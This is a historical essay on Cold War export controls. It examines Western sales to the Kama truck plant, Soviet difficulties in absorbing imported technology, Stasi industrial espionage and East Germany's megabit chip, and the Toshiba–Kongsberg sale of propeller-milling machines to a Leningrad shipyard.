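In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build the world's largest truck factory on the Kama River, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow. Antony Sutton, a fierce critic of East–West trade, wrote that it covered 36 square miles and produced 100,000 ten-ton trucks, trailers and off-road vehicles a year (reposted by Exploring Real History, 2019). Several Soviet plants already made trucks, and European companies could supply much of what Kama needed, so Sutton exaggerated when he wrote that the design and key equipment had to come from the United States because the Soviets had no automotive technology.

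GAO examined two of the American sales. In 1972 a machine-tool company received licences for five milling machines, three of them numerically controlled, meaning that coded instructions guided the cutting tool. They were the first CoCom-embargoed American exports to the project. Officials concluded that Sweden, West Germany and Italy could supply equivalent numerically controlled machines, but they relied partly on the applicant's information and visited no foreign manufacturers. Nixon had already decided that American companies should take part in the project, and the committee mainly discussed whether his decision covered embargoed machines.

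The second sale, in 1975, was a large computer to run the plant's foundry. It could also have done calculations for weapons research, so a Pentagon-led task force drew up ten safeguards. The supplier's staff would stay at the plant for four or five years, monitor the computer's use and teach Soviet personnel only what they needed to operate the foundry. The company refused to let its employees collect usage data for the US government, because the Soviets might accuse them of spying. As a compromise, a plant representative would send monthly reports to the American embassy, and the company would countersign them. When auditors later asked for the licence, the Commerce Department could not find it, and other documents suggested that the licence might have omitted the limits on teaching.

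The safeguards covered the computer and did not restrict who received the trucks. The factory was supposed to serve the civilian economy, but the Soviet state owned both it and the army, and a heavy truck needs little alteration to carry military supplies. The units that invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 had Kama trucks among their vehicles. Members of Congress who had opposed détente publicised this as proof that trade was equipping the Soviet military. It does show that civilian safeguards could not keep a general-purpose product out of military use, but not that the invasion depended on Kama, because the army could also draw on older plants such as Gorky and Likhachev.

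Those plants had Western help too. In 1971 Nixon allowed an American company to sell 311 gear-cutting machines to them and a third factory. The machines were subject to American export controls but not CoCom's. He had turned down the sale three times, at first because of the state of relations with Moscow. Officials then tried to use the licences to get Soviet help for American prisoners in Vietnam. By the time he approved the sale, even the Pentagon expected it to have little or no effect on Soviet military capability.

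The invasion ended this policy. The United States suspended all validated licences for the Soviet Union and permanently revoked some of them. Besides the freeze on CoCom exceptions, American officials pressed their allies to restrict more computers, including personal models with common commercial uses. A case involving metal coatings for gas turbines shows how little revoking a licence could recover. Commerce had licensed the sale in 1978 after the Pentagon dropped its objections. By January 1980 the company had handed over all the technical data and part of the training, but most of the production equipment was still in the United States. The government could still stop the equipment, but it could not take back the know-how, which Bucy's task force had considered more important.

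### Chemical plants and photocopiers

How much a Soviet factory gained from an imported machine depended on what happened after delivery. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* divided the process of acquiring and using Western technology into six stages: finding a Western plant or machine, requesting funds, negotiating with suppliers, installing and first using the equipment, assimilating it, and spreading it to other factories. Export controls mostly affect the first four stages. The CIA treated the fact that the process was taking longer as a symptom of Soviet difficulties in using the technology.

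The British economist Philip Hanson studied the Soviet chemical industry, which imported a large amount of Western plant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* summarises his finding that the first wave of imports left the industry dependent on further imports rather than able to build such plants itself. Soviet managers were reluctant to run the equipment on their own judgement. In one case they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands, which direction to turn the valve and how many turns to give it.

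The valve story is only an anecdote, and a cautious manager might want very precise instructions for a dangerous process. But Hanson's more general explanation was that Soviet managers could not expect the same rewards as their Western counterparts for taking risks with new technology. A manager who modified the process, or built the next plant with Soviet equipment, would be responsible for any failure, while one who followed the supplier's instructions exactly could blame someone else if production stopped. These incentives discouraged absorption, and wider access to Western suppliers would have done little to change them.

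The Soviets had 4,000 Xerox photocopiers, and Merton reports that many went unused. The 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand, but this doesn't by itself show that copiers stood idle. If there were many more offices than copiers, most offices may never have had one, and an ordinary office copier may have been too small for engineering drawings.

There was also a political reason to leave copiers unused. The Soviet authorities supervised them because people could use them to reproduce banned writing. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that copiers had spread to more than 60,000 organisations, and that the ministry responsible was only then drafting rules to let organisations take charge of their own machines. The survey is therefore good evidence that buying a machine did not guarantee its use. It is weaker evidence that Soviet engineers could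 not absorb new technology, since police supervision would not have stopped them from using a grinder or a chemical reactor.

Broader assessments agree with Hanson's. Merton cites the economist Morris Bornstein, who concluded in 1985 that Western technology had brought the Soviet Union only modest productivity gains because Soviet industry struggled to absorb it. The CIA had concluded in 1969 that the Soviet system delayed the introduction of imported plants and licensed technology and made them less effective.

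### How much faster the Soviet Union might have advanced

The sales suggest that without controls the Soviet Union would have advanced faster in particular products, but probably not much faster overall. Legal access helped most when the machine itself did the difficult work, as a precision grinder does. If the Bryant grinders accounted for the whole improvement in the accuracy of the 1979 missiles and had no substitute, refusing the sale might have delayed that accuracy by roughly nine years at most, until the next generation arrived in 1988. Given the Swiss machines, the Loza plant and the other changes to the missiles, the actual delay would have been much shorter, perhaps a year or two, though no document gives a figure.

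More open trade would have let the Soviet chemical industry buy more modern plants, as far as the country's foreign currency allowed. But as with imported chip lines, each purchase would have narrowed the gap with the West only for a while.

Both conclusions probably understate the effect of the controls, because officials did not choose the sales at random. They most readily approved items that the Soviets could get elsewhere or that seemed to have little military value, so refusing them would have made the least difference. The items they continued to refuse, such as the faster computers that NSDM 247 kept under case-by-case review, might have helped the Soviets much more. Even the approved sales had limits. A factory could receive Western machine tools while its suppliers lacked the computers and chips to use them fully, and at Kama the American government wanted to limit what the supplier's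 staff taught.

The Bryant sale is a partial exception, because officials approved it knowing it would probably help the Soviet military. Soviet buyers were also selective, spending scarce foreign currency where they expected Western equipment to help most. The results of their purchases therefore look better than the results of unrestricted trade would have been.

Controls could also raise prices without blocking a purchase. In 1972 Nixon dropped American objections to another CoCom country's sale of chipmaking technology to Poland, the first such export to the Soviet bloc. When an American team later visited Polish plants, officials there said they could get any equipment they really wanted despite CoCom. But they said they would rather buy directly from American companies than pay possibly twice as much second-hand. If that was typical, ending controls could have doubled the amount of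 restricted equipment the bloc got for the same money, even if no new type of machine became available.

The largest uncertainty is whether the defence industry would have wasted open access to Western machines as civilian industry did. Soviet weapons makers had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes them as reasonably capable of innovation. Evidence from chemical plants and design offices therefore probably understates what weapons makers would have achieved with that access.

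## East Germany: industrial espionage and the megabit chip

East Germany was under the same export controls as the Soviet Union and relied increasingly on espionage to keep up with the West. The value of this espionage is better documented than that of Soviet collection, because East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged each delivery in a database that survived the collapse of the state. The main evidence for the Soviet Union is the savings its ministries claimed. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched the East German database to industry figures from both German states and found that espionage had significantly narrowed the productivity gap between them. Their discussion paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), has lower headline figures and describes the Stasi's methods and the statistical tests in detail. Yet East Germany's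 best-known attempt to catch up, a one-megabit memory chip, failed commercially.

### How the Stasi collected technology

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, collected technology mainly through the Sector for Science and Technology, part of its foreign intelligence branch. The sector had about 260 full-time staff in 1988. One of its departments handled machine building and embargoed goods, and another electronics. Before 1961 the Stasi could send agents west among the many East Germans emigrating. After the Berlin Wall went up, it recruited more of its informants in West Germany, particularly at universities. Most were engineers or scientists in middle-ranking jobs, such as Peter Köhler, who worked for Texas Instruments.

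As in the Soviet system, industry told the spies what it wanted. East German firms belonged to combines, large state-owned groups that each covered one industry. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) describes Stasi branch offices inside some combines, where senior employees suggested which Western technologies and publications to target. The optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena had one. Between 1977 and 1989 the Stasi gave the company material worth more than 8 million West German marks.

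The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with its arrival date, source and keywords. Half of the 2,968 sources delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics. By 1970 East German specialists had taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. In 1973 Robotron, a computer maker in Dresden, was producing 80 to 100 machines a year.

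### Comparing sectors in East and West

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Suppose output per worker in a sector rises by 10 percent and machinery per worker by 12 percent. Glitz and Meyersson assume that each extra 1 percent of machinery per worker adds 0.33 percent to output. The extra machinery then explains about 4 percentage points of the growth, and TFP accounts for the other 6. Better technology raises TFP, but so does better management or anything else that gets more output from the same workers and machines.

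They calculated TFP for 16 sectors in each German state from 1970 to 1989 and estimated this equation:

change in ln(A_W/A_E) over the next three years = ρ(S/Y) + ηP − θ ln(A_W/A_E) + sector effect + year effect

A_W and A_E are West and East German TFP in the sector. S/Y is the number of items the Stasi received about the sector over the previous three years, per million euros of East German output. P is the difference between the two states in patent applications per million euros of output, a proxy for ordinary research. The sector effects remove steady differences in growth between, say, textiles and chemicals, and the year effects remove changes common to all sectors. ρ is negative if a sector's gap narrowed by more than usual after the Stasi had received more information than usual about it.

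The main estimate of ρ is −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information (1.4 items per million euros) therefore narrowed the log gap by 6.9 points over three years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 points. In the published article, Glitz and Meyersson put the effect at 7.3 points.

### Reverse causation

The estimate would be wrong if the productivity gap affected the spying. When West German firms innovated quickly, for example, the gap widened and there was also more to steal, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. The Stasi may also have concentrated on sectors where planners already expected East Germany to catch up, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

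Glitz and Meyersson used two instruments, which are sources of variation in the flow of information that should be unrelated to a sector's prospects. The first uses only informants who were already active in 1970 and keeps their mix of sectors fixed as of that year, so later changes in the Stasi's priorities cannot affect it. The second uses productive informants who stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both instruments give larger effects than the main estimate, but the differences are not statistically significant.

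| Test | Estimate of ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.049 | 0.013 |
| Leaving out computers and electronics | −0.043 | 0.017 |
| Extra controls for high-technology imports | −0.049 | 0.029 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 | 0.025 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.121 | 0.035 |
| 18 other countries in place of East Germany | −0.015 | 0.022 |

The second instrument is less convincing. If West German counter-intelligence had pursued spies hardest in the sectors that were advancing fastest, the gap would have widened there even without the loss of information. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this but still preferred their smaller main estimate.

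The last row of the table is a placebo test. Information that reached East Berlin should not have helped France or Japan catch up with West Germany, and the estimate for the other countries is close to zero, at −0.015. But the test used output per worker, and the margin of error is wide enough to include −0.038, the corresponding estimate for East Germany. The placebo result is therefore consistent with the paper's interpretation but does little to confirm it, and the two instruments are better evidence.

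### Which information helped, and where

Espionage narrowed the gap most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West, probably because engineers who can almost make a product themselves learn more from a stolen document about it. The estimated effect was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two quarters, and −0.032 in the quarter furthest behind, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

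A few very good items seem to have produced most of the benefit. The Stasi graded about 40 percent of the items and rated only 2.8 percent of those "very valuable", but these had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are not very reliable, though. Items in the next category down, "valuable", had no significant effect, while some that the Stasi rated as low value apparently helped.

The paper does not compare embargoed sectors with others, but it does compare four groups of sectors by imports, on the reasoning that espionage should have helped most where East Germany could import least. The estimates for the four groups were similar. However, imports are only a rough measure of the embargo, since East Germany also lacked the Western currency to buy many unrestricted goods.

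Spying also seems to have displaced East German research. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced later patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output, roughly half the East German average. This estimate is less certain than the main one. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer who copies a Western design may learn a lot without having anything to patent.

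### The gap without espionage

In 1989 West German TFP was 189 percent higher than East German TFP, averaged across the sectors. The 2017 paper simulated what would have happened if the Stasi had collected nothing and East German firms had done more research to compensate. The ratio of West to East German TFP would have been 6.3 percent larger, making West German TFP about 207 percent higher.

Glitz and Meyersson's published article reports a larger effect. It concludes that the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage. Based on the earlier paper's figure for the 1989 gap, East German TFP would have fallen from about 35 to 30 percent of the West German level. An intermediate version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* gives 9.5 percent, measured as an increase in the gap. The estimated effect of one standard deviation hardly changed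 between the 2017 and 2020 versions, so the larger figure probably comes from changes to the simulation or the data. If the 13.3 percent is proportionally as uncertain as the main 2017 estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 20 percent, and even a 20 percent effect would have left East Germany far behind West Germany.

In computers and electronics, where the Stasi collected most, the gap widened from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. According to the 2017 simulation, it would have reached 562 percent without espionage.

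### The missing comparison without controls

None of these figures measures the effect of export controls. CoCom operated throughout the period, so the data contain no years without an embargo, and the year effects remove any tightening that affected every sector equally. The simulation removes espionage but keeps the controls in place. Removing the controls would also have changed the spying, because East Germany could have bought much of what it stole. The finding that espionage narrowed the gap is therefore compatible with the controls having done East Germany either great or very little harm.

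The database also has better records of information than of machinery. Buthmann's (2000) study of East German high technology and the Stasi treats illegal transfers of knowledge and of goods separately. If smuggled machines tended to reach the same sectors as stolen documents at about the same time, some of the benefit that Glitz and Meyersson attribute to information came from the machines.

The study also omits military benefits, so it does not estimate how much the Stasi eroded the West's military lead. All 16 sectors are branches of civilian industry, although Glitz and Meyersson's appendix lists "military technology" as the second most common keyword in the database.

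### The megabit programme

In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party received a report that the country was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, the leadership responded with industrial espionage and billions of marks for research. One aim was to keep selling East German machinery abroad, since machines increasingly needed electronic controls.

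The most ambitious project was a memory chip that could store one megabit, about a million binary digits. In 1986 the leadership commissioned it from a research centre in Dresden, which was to work with Carl Zeiss Jena. That November the head of Zeiss, Wolfgang Biermann, asked the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip", for delivery in 1987. According to the database, the material arrived late. In May 1988 a source called Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits, and a memory chip followed in June. On 3 September a source called Joker obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip. The Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled.

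Nine days later, on 12 September 1988, the developers publicly presented a finished chip, the U61000, to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. If the database dates are right, Joker's material came too late to help with that sample, though it could still have helped with production. Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* (2024) reports that some staff swapped the original chip for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and that one of them still has the original.

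The Stasi also got help from Toshiba, then a leading maker of memory chips. *Out of Sight*, a scholarly article about the Stasi agent Gerhardt Ronneberger, reports that he acquired embargoed chip and microprocessor designs from the company. This was separate from Toshiba Machine's sale of milling machines to Leningrad. A German report by Köppe on the embargo trade also examines Toshiba's connection with East Germany's circuit-board factories, along with cases involving Siemens and the equipment maker Leybold-Heraeus. It describes the West German government's response between 1978 and 1987 as a chronology of inaction.

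Marotz reports that East Germany made the U61000 only in small quantities, at about 100 times the cost of Toshiba's chip. Park recalls in the German weekly Jungle World that the chip nevertheless made it look as if East Germany had cut the West's lead to three years and was catching up very quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in July 1989, less than ten months after the ceremony, IBM was making four-megabit chips at a plant in West Germany.

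The East German chip may have been so expensive because the plant and development costs were spread over few chips, and because the yield was probably low for a chip of more than half a square centimetre. IBM also used silicon discs 200 millimetres across, while the newest East German line that Wikipedia's *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt* mentions opened in 1990 and used five-inch discs. The larger disc has about two and a half times the area, so each pass through the factory can produce far more chips of a given size.

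### How espionage could pay while the megabit chip failed

The statistical result hardly depends on the megabit chip. It is an average across 16 sectors, and leaving out computers and electronics barely changes it. More importantly, it excludes the material for the chip, which arrived in 1988. The equation compares information from one three-year period with productivity growth in the next, and the data end in 1989, so the last deliveries it counts came in 1986. The Stasi also received the most items in 1988, so the paper cannot show whether this final and largest effort was worthwhile.

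Copying could also raise productivity even if the products would not sell in the West. In 1980 East Germany began making the U880, an unlicensed clone of the American company Zilog's Z80 microprocessor that reproduced even the original's bugs. From 1982 Robotron used it in an office computer, the A 5120, and delivered about 17,000 of these machines, including a later version. An office that had no computer before could benefit from a machine several years out of date, and customers in the Soviet bloc had few alternatives. Just two East German plants made about 145 million ordinary chips of this kind in 1989. After reunification in 1990 the same plants had to compete at world prices, and most of their products became unsaleable.

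The productivity figures themselves may be unreliable, because planners set East German prices and an overpriced copy might have counted as valuable output. Glitz and Meyersson used statistics meant to correct for this with West German prices from 1990. Their published article also has a chart, reproduced by the American Economic Association (2020), that compares the flow of intelligence with the number of microcomputers East Germany made. The number of machines does not depend on prices, although it does not show how good they were.

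East German engineers kept copying American processors until the end of the GDR. From 1986 they worked on a clone of the main chip in Digital Equipment's MicroVAX computer for a new Robotron machine. Some American designers evidently expected to be copied. Chronik der Mauer's *December 1983* reproduces a photograph, from the Stasi's files, of an American VAX circuit with a message to copyists that the Stasi translated as "When will you finally stop stealing".

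Historians have generally judged the programme more harshly than Glitz and Meyersson did. Kristie Macrakis argued that it failed because spying required secrecy while good research required openness, and because money spent on stealing technology did not go into developing it. *Out of Sight* concludes that even Ronneberger's greatest successes did not matter, since East Germany still could not narrow the gap. The statistics support Macrakis on the damage to domestic research. But although the gap did not narrow, in electronics it would probably have been wider without the espionage.

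It is harder to say whether the programme was worth its cost. Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. The foreign intelligence branch's last chief gave its annual operating budget as 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks. Comparing these figures overstates how profitable the espionage was, because the budget leaves out the laboratories and factories that had to turn the information into products, which were the main expense for the megabit chip.

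## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of propeller-milling machines

Unlike the manufacturers that Bruchhausen and Mueller deceived, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, knew who the real buyer was. In the early 1980s they supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled machines for cutting propellers, lied about them to their own governments and sent staff to install them. American officials later blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines much harder to hear, and estimates in Washington put the damage as high as $30 billion.

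### How a propeller makes noise

Sea water blocks light but carries sound a long way, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, reports that around 1977 an American listening cable picked up a submarine in the Pacific 6,000 kilometres away. A submarine's noise comes from its engines and reactor pumps, from water flowing past the hull, and from the propeller.

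A propeller blade drives a submarine forward partly by lowering the water pressure on its front face. If the pressure falls far enough, the water boils and forms bubbles, which collapse noisily when they reach higher pressure. This process, called cavitation, begins only above a certain speed, because the drop in pressure grows roughly with the square of the blade's speed. A bump or an error in the blade's curve lowers the pressure further at that spot. If the flaw makes the drop 20 percent larger, cavitation begins at a speed about 9 percent lower (1/√1.2 is about 0.91), and the submarine has to travel more slowly or deeper to stay quiet.

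A propeller also makes noise when it isn't cavitating. The hull, the rudders and the sail (the tower on top of a submarine) leave patches of slower water behind them, and the force on each blade changes as it passes through a patch. A seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces 14 of these pulses of force a second, which make a low tone that carries far. The changing force also makes the blades vibrate, and eddies from their rear edges can make them ring. Designers can weaken the pulses by sweeping the blades back into a sickle shape, so that each blade enters the slow water gradually. An article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in September 1987 gave this as the reason for the unusual propellers on some foreign submarines.

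### What the machines and controllers did

A quiet design is useful only if a factory can reproduce it accurately on every blade. Workers first cast the propeller, then cut away the surplus metal and, if measurements show errors, correct the surface by hand. A milling machine does the cutting with a rotating tool. Each direction in which it can move or tilt the tool or the workpiece is called an axis. A machine that can move along five axes at once can bring the cutter to any point on a twisted blade at any angle. Toshiba Machine's largest model, the MBP-110, had nine axes. The extra four probably helped it reach between large overlapping blades without stopping to reposition the propeller.

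The MBP-110 was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. Wicken gives its weight as 100 to 120 tonnes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives over 220,000 kilograms, but that figure is probably in pounds, which would match Wicken's.

Kongsberg's controller, the NC 2000, read a list of positions and turned it into simultaneous commands to the machine's motors. Kongsberg also supplied programming units for preparing those lists and software for designing and producing propellers. The Soviet yard needed a controller of this kind to use the machine's nine axes together. CoCom's rules allowed sales of controllers that moved no more than two axes at once, and governments could license sales of controllers that moved three.

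These machines were what the Bucy task force called keystone equipment. The Soviets could benefit from them without copying them because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, one or two machines could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance.

### From Moscow to the Leningrad yard

In autumn 1979 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find suppliers of computer-controlled milling machines. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) dates the approach to early 1980. Wako's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, was to make the contacts, and the company found Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 percent owned by the electronics giant Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako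 because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over the deal.

The Soviet buyers insisted on Kongsberg's controllers and told both companies that they wanted better equipment than the rules allowed. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. Its data division had hardly ever made a profit and was facing closure. The division had chosen to specialise in controllers for complicated machines, where its big competitors were weak, but CoCom did not let it sell these controllers in the East. Bernard Green, the Englishman who ran its sales to communist countries, later said that Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had kept to CoCom's rules.

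Both companies then used false papers to apply for export licences. Toshiba Machine told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. Kongsberg described its controller as the permitted two-axis version. Neither country's customs service was equipped to check such claims against the machines, so the controls depended in practice on exporters' honesty.

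Time magazine summarised an investigation that a New York law firm carried out for Toshiba Corporation. According to the law firm, Toshiba Machine's president told his export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". When Soviet officials visited the factory, engineers demonstrated only simple functions during working hours and showed the machines' full capabilities after everyone else had gone home. The firm also concluded that the deception had not spread beyond the subsidiary, a finding that favoured its client.

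Toshiba Machine delivered the four machines to the Baltic shipyard in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and had installed two by December 1983. In April 1983 it also sold the Soviets four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, this time disguised as drilling equipment, and all four were working by late 1984. Employees of both companies travelled to Leningrad to assemble the equipment, get it running and train the staff. Toshiba's contract also included five years of service and spare parts, so the yard received all the help a legal customer would have.

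### When the sale came to light

The records of the investigations show that CoCom learned the essential facts from Kumagai more than a year before the date some accounts give for the discovery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, for example, says that American intelligence analysts found advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987, which led to an investigation that identified the two companies.

Wako had dismissed Kumagai, who allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him. When Toshiba refused, he wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. CoCom could not investigate for itself. According to Wrubel, it had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. It informed the Japanese government, and MITI questioned Toshiba Machine, whose executives all told the same false story. Meanwhile, employees burned documents in the factory's furnaces.

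The case might have ended there if the Pentagon had not pursued it. In December 1986 two of its senior officials, Stephen Bryen and Fred Iklé, flew to Tokyo and described the sale in detail. Japan began a full investigation only after Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approached his Japanese counterpart directly. American delegates told Norway about Kongsberg's part at a CoCom meeting on 26–27 January 1987. Norwegian officials were sceptical because earlier American accusations against Norwegian companies had proved wrong, and the trade ministry found nothing suspicious in Kongsberg's licence applications, which the company had falsified.

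On 12 March 1987 Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had led the campaign for stricter controls, told Congress that companies in two allied countries had badly damaged American security. Someone then leaked the companies' names to the Washington Times. Norwegian police searched Kongsberg's archives on 21 March and soon confirmed the American allegations. In Japan, MITI called in the police after the leak, and company employees confessed under questioning.

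The story about the analysts may still be partly true. In King's College London's version, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. That would explain why American officials took Kumagai's letter more seriously than MITI did. But the letter dates from 1985, so governments had heard of the sale before they confirmed it in 1987.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

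Congress was impressed by the claim that the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its earlier level. That is a large change, a fall of 13 decibels in sound power, but whether it was unusual depends on the starting date. Researchers at Norway's defence research institute estimated that the Soviets had been halving their submarines' noise every three years through many small improvements, and Wicken dates the start of this progress to the late 1960s. At that rate a twentyfold reduction takes 13 years, so a submarine of 1985 would have been twenty times quieter than one of 1972 even if progress had never sped up.

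The dates when new submarine classes appeared are a better test. The table compares Wicken's dates, plus the Victor III's, to the dates when Western machine tools arrived.

| Period | Machine tools for propellers | New submarine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | French five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers | |
| Late 1970s | | Victor III (attack) |
| 1981–82 | Kongsberg signs the contract for the Toshiba machines | Oscar (cruise missile), Kilo (diesel attack) |
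| 1983 | Two nine-axis machines in place by December | Typhoon (ballistic missile) |
| 1984 | The other Toshiba machines start work | Sierra (attack) |
| 1985 | | Akula and Mike (attack), Delta IV (ballistic missile) |

The Toshiba machines cannot explain the quietness of the early Victor IIIs, which went to sea about five years before the first machine arrived. American naval intelligence dated the steady narrowing of the noise gap between Soviet and American submarines from that class. The Oscar, Kilo and probably Typhoon classes also came too early to have benefited from the machines.

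Akula is the most important case. In 1989 the Naval Submarine League, an American association, quoted the director of US naval intelligence as saying that Akula had reached noise levels he had not expected of the Soviets until the early 1990s. The first Akula appeared little more than a year after the yard installed its first Toshiba machines. That is too little time to design and build a nuclear submarine, so the hull, the reactor and the machinery mountings could not have benefited from the sale. The propeller might have benefited, because a yard can fit one late in construction.

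A shipyard can also replace the propeller of an existing submarine, whereas most other ways of making it quieter require a new design. Some in Washington told of an American submarine that followed a noisy Soviet one to its harbour and found it much quieter when it next came out. A new propeller is a reasonable explanation, although machinery repairs during the same visit could have had a similar effect.

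### Other explanations

Soviet designers probably knew what a quiet propeller should look like before they had the Toshiba machines. An American specialist in anti-submarine warfare told the Washington Post that the real breakthrough had been in design and engineering, not in milling. Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could finish good propellers by hand, as American yards still did to a large extent. Hand finishing was slow, so the machines mainly let the yard make more propellers. The Norwegian government shared this view and considered the extra output serious, since the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines.

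But most of those submarines had other faults that a new propeller would not fix. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence judged that modern diesel submarines had become so quiet that passive listening was no longer enough to detect them. Engineers can isolate a diesel submarine's machinery much better than a reactor and its pumps, and Wicken infers that machinery was still the main source of noise on nuclear submarines. The Naval Submarine League's editor expected the Soviets to have no more than about 50 very quiet nuclear submarines by 2000. Those would have needed three or four propellers a year, plus spares, which skilled workers could perhaps have made by hand. The machines would have helped most in refitting the older fleet, where quieter propellers were least useful.

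The Soviets had Western help with making propellers before the Toshiba sale. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg supplied controllers for five-axis milling machines made by the French company Ratier-Forest. Soviet customers used most of these machines to make ship propellers, turbine blades and model propellers. The buyers included a shipyard in Kiev and the Baltic yard in Leningrad, which later received the Toshiba machines. The Toshiba machines were larger and more capable, but the Baltic yard had probably used computer-controlled milling before they arrived.

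John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that John Walker's spy ring was "in no small measure" responsible for the Soviets' learning how to build quiet submarines. Walker, a former Navy warrant officer, and his ring sold the Soviets naval secrets for 17 years, until his arrest in 1985. The secrets included the locations of underwater listening equipment. According to Wrubel, the Soviets learned from Walker's information that the Americans were tracking their submarines by propeller noise, so Soviet buyers went looking for better machine tools.

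The Soviets would have learned from Walker's information how urgent the problem was, but it would not have enabled them to make the propellers, so the machines could still have mattered. His information does weaken the evidence from Soviet submarines that passed American defences undetected in the mid-1980s, because a captain who knew where the listening equipment lay could avoid it even in a noisy boat.

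The officials who gave these explanations were also involved in other disputes. Weinberger and Perle wanted to keep strict export controls while Congress was considering looser ones, and the machines were their best example. The Navy was asking for money for new detection equipment. Jarl Johnsen, a Norwegian defence researcher who had advised the official committee studying the sale, said the Americans had exaggerated its effects. But Norway was then facing demands for compensation, and a senior colleague toned down his statement. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, gave the most balanced assessment. He told Congress that the Soviets mostly had not bought or stolen their advances in quietening and hull design from the United States, but that espionage and technology transfer had helped them in acoustics and production technology.

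The machines therefore probably helped the Soviets make more good propellers, sooner and with more consistent quality. The submarine classes that most worried Western navies would have been much quieter than their predecessors even without them.

### The $30 billion estimate

Wicken reports damage estimates of $1 billion to $30 billion, and King's College London reports estimates of up to $100 billion. A range this wide suggests that people were calculating different things. The $30 billion figure seems to have been the cost of a new generation of anti-submarine systems. The U.S. Naval Institute's article reported that the United States had suggested this price while seeking damages from Japan and Norway. At a Senate hearing in June 1987, the cost of repairing the harm was given as $20 to $30 billion.

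That sum counts as damage from the sale only if quieter submarines had made the existing listening systems obsolete, the Toshiba machines were the whole reason, and the United States would otherwise never have replaced the systems. The second condition conflicts with the evidence on Walker and Soviet design. The third is also doubtful, because the Navy had already spent or budgeted $15 billion for research on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987. That programme began before the Leningrad yard could have made many propellers on the new machines.

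The $30 billion figure that Congress heard is more than 1,700 times the $17 million price of the first four machines. A more cautious estimate would count only the cost of buying the new systems earlier. If quieter submarines brought $30 billion of spending forward by five years, the cost at 5 percent annual interest would be about $6.5 billion. If the machines were responsible for a tenth of the problem, their share would be $650 million. These inputs are invented, and the result is only about 2 percent of the figure that Congress heard, but it is still almost 40 times what the Soviets paid for the machines. The sale could therefore have been a very bad bargain for the seller's side even if it did not cause most of the problem.

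### Penalties in Japan, Norway and the United States

Japanese police arrested several Toshiba Machine employees, and the company's president resigned, as did two executives of the parent corporation. The government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to them for three months. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone promised Weinberger that such a sale would not happen again, and the two agreed to strengthen anti-submarine defences together, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology*. Japan was soon investigating some 20 other companies.

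Norway had more trouble prosecuting anyone, because breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime there. The police could charge Green only with giving the trade ministry false information. At first they charged no one else, which infuriated members of Congress. In October they brought the number of suspects to three. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to President Reagan promising criminal penalties for breaches of the embargo, a longer statute of limitations, and better licensing and customs inspection, but her government refused to pay damages.

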